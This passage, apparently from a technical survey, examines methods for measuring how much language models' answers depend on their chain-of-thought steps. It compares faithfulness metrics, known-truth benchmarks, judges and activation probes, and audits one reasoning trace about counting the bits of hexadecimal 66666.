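|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.280 | −0.320 |
| MedQA, Phi-4 | −0.240 | −0.233 |
| MedQA, distilled DeepSeek-R1 70B | −0.105 | −0.111 |
| StrategyQA, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.210 | −0.101 |
| StrategyQA, Phi-4 | −0.071 | −0.233 |
| StrategyQA, distilled DeepSeek-R1 70B | −0.182 | −0.240 |

The figures are close on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and within 0.02 of each other on GPQA-Diamond, where most are near zero. On StrategyQA, the order of the models changes with the measure. Llama has the strongest correlation with early answering and the weakest with counterfactual editing.

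Similar correlations with a third score don't show that two measures agree. If their correlations with it are r₁ and r₂, their correlation with each other can be anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)].

For Llama on MedQA, this runs from −0.82 to almost 1. Correlating the two measures directly would settle the question.

The disagreement on StrategyQA could be partly due to chance, since each bootstrap sample covered only 20 questions with ten responses each. The measures also score wrong answers differently. Revalor and colleagues' early-answering score is 1 minus the share of truncated chains that lead to the correct answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer wherever its chain is truncated therefore scores 1, as if it needed the whole chain. Counterfactual editing measures whether the answer changes at all, so the same model would score 0 if no edit changed its answer.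 Measuring agreement with the original answer in both tests would remove this difference.

### Cases where researchers know the truth

If two measures disagree, comparing them can't show which one is right. To find out, researchers have to test both on a case in which someone has set what the model's answer depends on.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited facts in a model to create cases where it is known which explanation is faithful. For example, one copy of a model is edited so that it gives Berlin as the capital of France, and another so that it gives London. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. In another task, the model counts how many of "countertop", "grape"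 and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is 2 both before and after an edit that makes the countertop a fruit and the grape furniture.

The main experiments put the false fact in the prompt and used explanations written to match each version of the facts. Zaman and Srivastava then counted how often a measure gave the faithful explanation the higher score:

diagnosticity = (number of pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (number of pairs).

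A measure that assigned continuous scores at random would get 0.5. These are the results for measures of chains of thought, with Qwen-2.5-7B first and Gemma-2-9B second. CC-SHAP compares how much each word of the question contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation.

| Measure | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
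| Filler | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| Paraphrases | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |

No measure beat chance in all eight comparisons. Paraphrasing came closest, with five, but it gives higher scores when the answer stays the same, so it doesn't test whether the answer relies on the content. No measure significantly beat chance on questions that needed several facts. On fact checking, filler did very well for Qwen but far worse than chance for Gemma, usually scoring the wrong explanation higher. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that incomplete or meaningless text may itself disrupt a model, regardless of how faithful the original was.

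The good results for Qwen also depended on how the experimenters changed the belief. When they edited the model's weights instead of the prompt, the fact-checking scores fell from 0.75 to 0.48 for early answering and from 0.82 to 0.46 for filler. Zaman and Srivastava report a correlation of 0.91 between the scores from the two editing methods on this task. But that figure includes two measures of explanations written after the answer, and both measures scored almost zero with either method. Among the other six measures, the correlation is not positive.

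Those near-zero scores are partly due to the formula, which counts a tie as a failure. Both measures give only yes-or-no results. If those results were decided by coin flips, half of the pairs would tie and the score would be 0.25. Yes-or-no versions of the tests in the table have the same problem. On fact checking for Qwen, early answering scored 0.03 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.75 when it used the change in probability. This is a good reason to record probabilities, but it isn't evidence that yes-or-no versions usually score the wrong explanation higher.

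In some cases, it is doubtful which explanation is really faithful. Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits by testing whether the model found the faithful explanation more probable than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact checking, but less than half the time on analogies. The edits may have failed on analogies, which makes a score such as CC-SHAP's 0.94 for Gemma hard to interpret.

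A larger problem for measuring causal reliance is that the experiment establishes only which explanation matches the model's beliefs. Both explanations support the same answer, so the model may rely on either. A model that reads "Berlin is the capital of France" may rely on that sentence to answer no, even if it believed that London is the capital. If it relies equally on both explanations, a perfect measure of reliance would not consistently score either one higher. The poor scores are therefore strong evidence against using these tests to identify a model's underlying reasons, but much weaker evidence against using them to measure how much its answer depends on the text.

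#### Other sources of known cases

Pan and Pan describe a newer benchmark, Bona Fide, which takes its ground truth from correct answers given without a chain of thought and from responses that follow a wrong hint. A model that can answer without a chain doesn't need one, and a model that gives an unusual wrong answer after a hint was probably influenced by it, but neither fact shows which written step mattered. Pan and Pan's own arithmetic tasks have an exact correct answer after an edit, but that answer doesn't show which steps the model used.

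Other benchmarks rely on human judgement. *FaithCoT-Bench* includes traces annotated by experts, and *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested a step-removal score against human labels. These labels help find bad arguments, but an annotator can't see what would have happened if the model had written something else. They can also cause practical problems, as when *Two Regimes* found that its benchmark's documentation and data gave conflicting meanings for four label codes.

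Some experiments from earlier sections come closer to a known case of reliance. The small transformers that He and colleagues trained to track rotations were always right with their chains and no better than chance without them, so a measure that showed no reliance anywhere in those chains would be wrong. Pruthi and colleagues' networks provide the same kind of test for attention weights, because they are known to use words to which they give almost no attention.

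### Judging importance from the text

Interventions take a lot of compute, so it would help to identify the steps that matter just by reading the trace. Du and colleagues tested whether language models can do this. They used the consequential steps they had found by resampling, meaning those that clearly changed the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. They asked four language models to rate each step's advantage, which is how much the step changes that chance, from −1 to 1. They also trained critics, which are the same four models with an added output that predicts the chance of reaching the answer after each step. The change in this prediction from one step to the next estimates the advantage.

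Only 1.8% of the steps in the main test set were consequential, so a judge that called every step unimportant would be right 98.2% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore ranked the steps by predicted importance and measured precision, the share of the top-ranked steps that are consequential. They averaged precision as they moved down the ranking until they had included every consequential step. This average is the area under the precision–recall curve, and a random ranking scores about 0.018 on it.

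Even a perfect judge would not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. To estimate the highest realistic score, Du and colleagues split the rollouts in half and used one half to predict the labels computed from the other. The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored a ninth of this noise ceiling, and a sixth of it on a separate mathematics competition. Larger judges did better but still scored poorly.

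The critics did better, especially on responses with incorrect answers:

| | Incorrect responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, critics | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling for the area | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, critics | 0.55–0.60 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Noise ceiling for that precision | 0.61–0.62 | 0.72 |

In incorrect responses, when the critics picked 0.5% of steps, their precision was about as high as the labels allowed. When they picked 2%, it fell to about half the maximum. Du and colleagues note that the model often arrives at a wrong answer in the step that states it, which is easy to recognise. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to spot than the idea that makes a solution work.

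The text of correct responses may contain little usable information about which steps are consequential. Larger critics did hardly better than small ones, which supports this. But the critics were trained on only about 1,200 responses to some 120 problems, and few of the steps were consequential, so more training data might help more than a larger model.

### Decoding importance from activations

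Nikankin and colleagues found that a model's internal activations predict which steps are important much better than an untrained judge does. Using their gradient-based removal procedure, they labeled steps as removable if they were discarded in the first stage and important if they remained at the end, and left out those discarded in between. For each labeled step, they averaged the activations over its tokens and trained a small network to predict the label.

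The probes were right at least 80% of the time on test sets with equal numbers of important and removable steps, where guessing gives 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same problem and trace, reached at most 60%. The activations at a step can't be affected by later text, so the probe predicts importance before the model writes the steps that depend on it. The probes' accuracy fell by 10–20 percentage points when the model processed a step without the preceding text. Probes on all layers together did better than probes on any single layer, and simple features such as a step's length or position explained little of the predictions.

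Since the labels came from gradients, the probes might have learned something about the gradient procedure instead of importance in general. Nikankin and colleagues checked for this by repeating the test with other labels. Their probes cover only correct mathematics traces, so they may not work as well on other traces.

#### Why the two results are compatible

At first sight, the studies disagree about whether importance can be predicted in correct responses. Much of the difference comes from how common important steps are in the test. Suppose a probe identifies 80% of important steps and wrongly flags 20% of the others. It is right 80% of the time on a balanced test set. If only 1.8% of steps are important, as in Du and colleagues' data, the share of flagged steps that really are important is

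(0.018 × 0.80) / (0.018 × 0.80 + 0.982 × 0.20) ≈ 0.07.

By that standard, a probe with 80% accuracy looks about as weak as Du and colleagues' critics do on correct responses. Leaving out the middle steps also makes Nikankin and colleagues' test easier.

The studies also predict different things. A required step with no advantage, as in the Boolean example, would count as unimportant under Du and colleagues' measure but could count as important under Nikankin and colleagues'. A probe could therefore learn to recognise which steps can't be removed, yet learn nothing about which steps change the model's chances of success.

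A model computes its activations from the text, so anything a probe finds in them must follow from the text and the model's weights. The results therefore don't show that activations contain information missing from the text. Nikankin and colleagues also gave one model's traces to another model and trained probes on the second model's activations. Those probes predicted the first model's labels about as well as probes trained on the first model's own activations. The second model received only the text, so the text must contain much of the information, even though Gemini couldn't extract it when prompted.

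Training therefore explains at least part of the gap between the probes and Gemini. Text classifiers trained on the same labels did worse than the probes, but Du and colleagues' critics also did much better than untrained judges. A fairer comparison would train a critic and a probe on the same traces and labels, then test both on traces with the natural share of important steps.

Both approaches still need interventions, because their training labels come from rollouts or removals. Once trained, a probe or critic could be used to screen steps, as attention can. Checking a sample of the rejected steps would matter most in correct responses, where the critics missed most of the consequential steps.

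## A worked audit of one reasoning trace

Bogdan and colleagues applied all their methods to a trace in which a model works out how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The model correctly answered 19. They printed most of the trace, so an auditor can check their conclusions sentence by sentence. The purpose of the audit is to identify which sentences the answer depended on.

### The arithmetic and the trace

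As described earlier, the model first counts four bits for each of the five digits, which makes 20. But the digit 6 is 0110 in binary, so the full number is

0110 0110 0110 0110 0110,

and the zero at the front doesn't count, just as 042 is a two-digit number. That leaves 3 + 4 × 4 = 19 bits. Converting to decimal gives the same result. The number equals 6 × (65,536 + 4,096 + 256 + 16 + 1) = 419,430, which lies between 2<sup>18</sup> = 262,144 and 2<sup>19</sup> = 524,288 and so takes 19 bits.

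The table summarises the printed part of the trace. The sentence numbers start at 0:

| Sentences | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Restates the problem and plans to multiply the number of digits by four |
| 6–11 | Counts five digits and concludes 20 bits |
| 12 | Decides to check, by converting the number or looking for a leading zero |
| 13–14 | Decides to calculate the decimal value |
| 15–33 | Works out 419,430 |
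| 34–41 | Works out 19 bits |
| 42–45 | Notices the conflict with 20 |
| 46–63 | Repeats both calculations and gets 19 again |
| 64–73 | Suggests leading zeros as the reason, but still wonders which answer is right |

After sentence 73, every rollout ended at 19.

### Finding the turning point

As described above, early answering misses sentence 13, so an auditor who used only this method would probably attribute the answer to the arithmetic that ends at sentence 41.

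Resampling gives a different result. The model's chance of ending at 19 fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13. In a post about the study, Bogdan and Macar describe sentence 13 as by far the most important in the trace.

Someone reading the trace might well have chosen sentence 12, where the model mentions both the conversion and the leading zero. But rollouts that kept sentence 12 could still go wrong. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13:

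| Replacement for sentence 13 | Final answer |
|---|---|
| Start with the first digit, which is 0110 | Wrong |
| Convert the number to decimal first | Right |
| Convert the first few digits to binary | Wrong |
| Think about the conversion process | Wrong |
| Convert the number step by step | Right |

The second replacement rewords the plan in sentence 13 and also led to 19. In the first, the model wrote 0110 with its leading zero and still got the wrong answer. This suggests that the plan to use decimal mattered more than the wording, but five examples can't establish it. Even if they were a random sample, two successes out of five would be compatible with a success rate from about 5% to 85%. A proper test would be to sort all 100 replacements by plan and compare their success rates.

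If the similarity filter counts the second replacement as different from sentence 13, the counterfactual score will also understate how much the plan matters, because the comparison group will include rollouts that follow the same plan.

### Blocks and links

Bogdan and colleagues used the 32 strongest receiver heads to divide the trace into blocks. Bogdan and Macar give six examples of sentences that receive high attention from these heads:

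- 20, where the model starts calculating the decimal value
- 34, where it recalls the formula for the number of bits
- 42, where it remembers its earlier answer of 20
- 46, where it decides to check its calculations
- 59, where it accepts the decimal value
- 64, where it returns to the conflict.

A reader could draw most of these boundaries from the text alone. Sentence 13, the turning point, is not among the six examples, so an auditor who resampled only those six would have missed it.

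Attention suppression adds the links between sentences mentioned earlier, which form two groups. The first group links sentence 12 to sentence 43, and sentence 43 to sentence 65. It also links sentence 12 to sentence 66, where the model suggests that leading zeros explain the difference. The second group links sentence 32 to sentences 46 and 59.

Bogdan and colleagues interpret the first group of links as a self-correction, in which two conflicting answers lead the model to look for an explanation. That reading is natural, but the experiment measured changes in the predicted words of later sentences and didn't test whether the final answer depended on them.

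The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 could also have a simpler cause, repeated wording. Sentence 12 is the only earlier place where the model mentions leading zeros, so blocking it removes the phrase as well as the idea. An auditor could change "leading zero" in sentence 12 to "a 0 at the front" and block the reworded sentence. If the effect on sentence 66 stayed as large, repeated wording would be an unlikely explanation. This objection applies less to the links from sentence 32, because sentences 46 and 59 repeat none of its numbers.

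The suppression results also count against Bogdan and Macar's statement that sentence 13 determines the contents of all the later sentences. Sentence 12 has direct effects on sentences 43 and 66, and the number 20, which the model returns to in sentences 42 and 64, comes from before sentence 13.

| Conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|
| The chance of 19 rises at sentence 13 | Intervention: resampling |
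| It rises because the model chooses decimal | Interpretation, with some support from the five replacements |
| The trace divides into blocks | Interpretation of attention weights |
| Sentence 12 directly affects the wording of sentence 66 | Intervention: attention suppression |
| The model corrects itself by resolving a conflict | Interpretation of the text and the links |
| The final answer depends on resolving that conflict | Not tested by these interventions |

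### A wrong answer to the same question

The dataset also contains a trace in which the same model gets this question wrong. Merck (2025), in *Locating Reasoning Errors with Active Sampling*, looked for the sentence where the model's chance of success dropped and found no clear one. In the trace's closing summary, the model writes that 419,430 takes 19 bits without leading zeros. It then answers 20, reasoning that each base-16 digit usually converts to four bits.

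So the model can convert the number to decimal, find 19 and still answer 20. Sentence 13 raises the chance of a correct answer but doesn't guarantee one. The same choice is still open late in the correct trace, where sentence 71 is a question about which of the two answers is right. Merck concludes that the model was knowingly wavering between two readings of the question. This is an interpretation of what the model wrote, so it needs the same caution as any reason the model states.

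The wrong trace gives the auditor a reason to examine sentences 42 to 73, which might otherwise seem like harmless checking after the answer had settled. The auditor can use the existing rollouts to calculate these sentences' combined advantage, which is the chance of reaching 19 after sentence 73 (about 1) minus the chance after sentence 41. If the chance after sentence 41 was 0.80, sentences 42 to 73 added 0.20.

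### What the audit costs

The average trace in the study has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A rollout from the beginning is about as long as the whole trace, and a rollout from near the end is very short, so the average is about half a trace, or 2,104 tokens. With 100 rollouts per sentence, the total is

144 × 100 × 2,104 ≈ 30.3 million tokens,

or about as much text as 7,200 complete traces. The other methods need far less. The figure for early answering assumes 100 forced answers of 10 tokens at each cut.

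| Method | Runs | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 14,400 rollouts | 30.3 million |
| Early answering | 14,500 forced answers | 0.15 million |
| Leave-one-out or attention suppression | 144 passes, plus one for the original | None |
| Receiver heads | 1 pass | None |

The 144 leave-one-out passes read about 0.6 million tokens in total. Reading is also faster than generating, because a model can process existing tokens in parallel but has to generate new ones one at a time.

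An auditor who only wants to find one large change can resample more selectively. Merck's method assumes that the chance of success has one value before some sentence and a lower value from that sentence on. It works as follows:

1. Treat every sentence as equally likely to be the place where the chance drops.
2. Run one rollout from the sentence where the result should reduce the uncertainty most.
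3. Update the probabilities of all the possible places.
4. Repeat until one place is clearly the most likely.

Merck generally found reasonable locations with 100 rollouts for a whole trace, about a hundredth of the usual number. But the method cannot report "no change", so it will return a location even in a trace like the wrong one above. It also assumes, before any rollouts, that the chance of success after the drop is very low, about 5% on average. An auditor would have to change these assumptions to find a rise like the one at sentence 13.

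### What 100 rollouts can detect

If a fraction p of n rollouts reach the answer, the standard error of that estimate is

√[p(1 − p) / n].

At p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error of each estimate is 0.05. The effect of a sentence is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07. The 95% interval extends about 14 points on each side, so a 10-point effect at a single sentence can't be distinguished from noise.

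Counterfactual importance is even noisier because it uses only the replacements with a different meaning. If 50 of the 100 replacements qualify, the standard error of the difference in success rates rises to about 0.09.

Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Pooling the rollouts from neighbouring sentences requires no additional ones. The table assumes that the true chance is close to 0.5 and rises by 10 percentage points, and that the auditor tests one sentence at the 5% level.

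| Design | Rollouts on each side | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting the effect | Tokens for the whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per sentence | 100 | 0.071 | 29% | 30 million |
| 400 per sentence | 400 | 0.035 | 81% | 121 million |
| 100 per sentence, pooling 5 sentences on each side | 500 | 0.032 | 89% | 30 million |
| 100 per sentence, pooling 10 sentences on each side | 1,000 | 0.022 | 99% | 30 million |

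Pooling works only if the chance stays level on each side of the sentence, as the changepoint test assumes. Here it was falling before sentence 13. Suppose it was 0.46, 0.42, 0.38, 0.34 and 0.30 at the five points up to that sentence. The pooled estimate would be 0.38, but the chance just before sentence 13 would be 0.30, so pooling would understate the jump by 8 percentage points.

Testing every sentence can also produce false positives. In a 144-sentence trace where the true chance was 0.5 throughout, about seven sentences would appear to have a significant effect, and the largest apparent rise would typically be about 0.19. An auditor should therefore compare the jump at sentence 13 with 0.19 as well as with zero. The largest measured jump also tends to overstate the true change, because jumps inflated by noise are more likely to be the largest.

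New rollouts at the chosen sentence solve both problems. For a trace of average length, running 400 rollouts on each side of sentence 13 would take about 3 million tokens, a tenth of the number used originally. The auditor should use only the new rollouts to estimate the size of the effect.

Accuracy can also fall because rollouts never finish. In another trace from the dataset, Merck found a sentence after which many rollouts repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. An audit should therefore count unfinished rollouts separately from wrong answers.

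### A template for the report

The last column fills in the template for the main finding about this trace.

| Field | What to state | The hexadecimal trace |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which step, which answer, and whether the effect is total or direct | Does writing sentence 13 raise the model's chance of ending at 19, including through later sentences? |
| Intervention | What changes, who writes the new text, and what happens to the later steps | Resample from just before and just after sentence 13. The model writes the replacement and everything that follows. |
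| Outcome | The quantity measured | The share of rollouts that end at 19 |
| Population | Which traces, and how the researchers chose them | One correct trace by one model, used as an illustration, on a problem that the model solves 25–75% of the time |
| Controls | What rules out other explanations | Both sides have the same number of new rollouts. Still to add: a question-only test, a count of unfinished rollouts and a comparison of replacements by plan. |
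| Uncertainty | Standard errors, and any selection of the largest effect | At most 0.05 for each estimate and 0.07 for the difference. Sentence 13 was the largest of many effects, so its size needs new rollouts. |
| Supported sentence | The strongest claim that the result justifies | "In this trace, the model became much more likely to answer 19 once it had decided to calculate the decimal value." |
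| Unknown | What the result leaves open | Whether the model could answer 19 without a trace, whether the answer needed sentences 42–73, and whether other models depend on the same decision |

The audit supports a conclusion about only one trace, and plans may matter less in other tasks. In *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, JeaniceK and colleagues found that the most important sentences in the legal reasoning traces they studied mostly recalled facts.

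Some of the gaps take little work to fill. A question-only test needs about 100 short answers. The public dataset also includes accuracy and importance scores for each part of a trace, according to *Thought Anchors vs Attention Anchors*, a visualisation built on it, so an auditor can look up the size of the jump at sentence 13 and the chance of reaching 19 after sentence 41 without generating any text.
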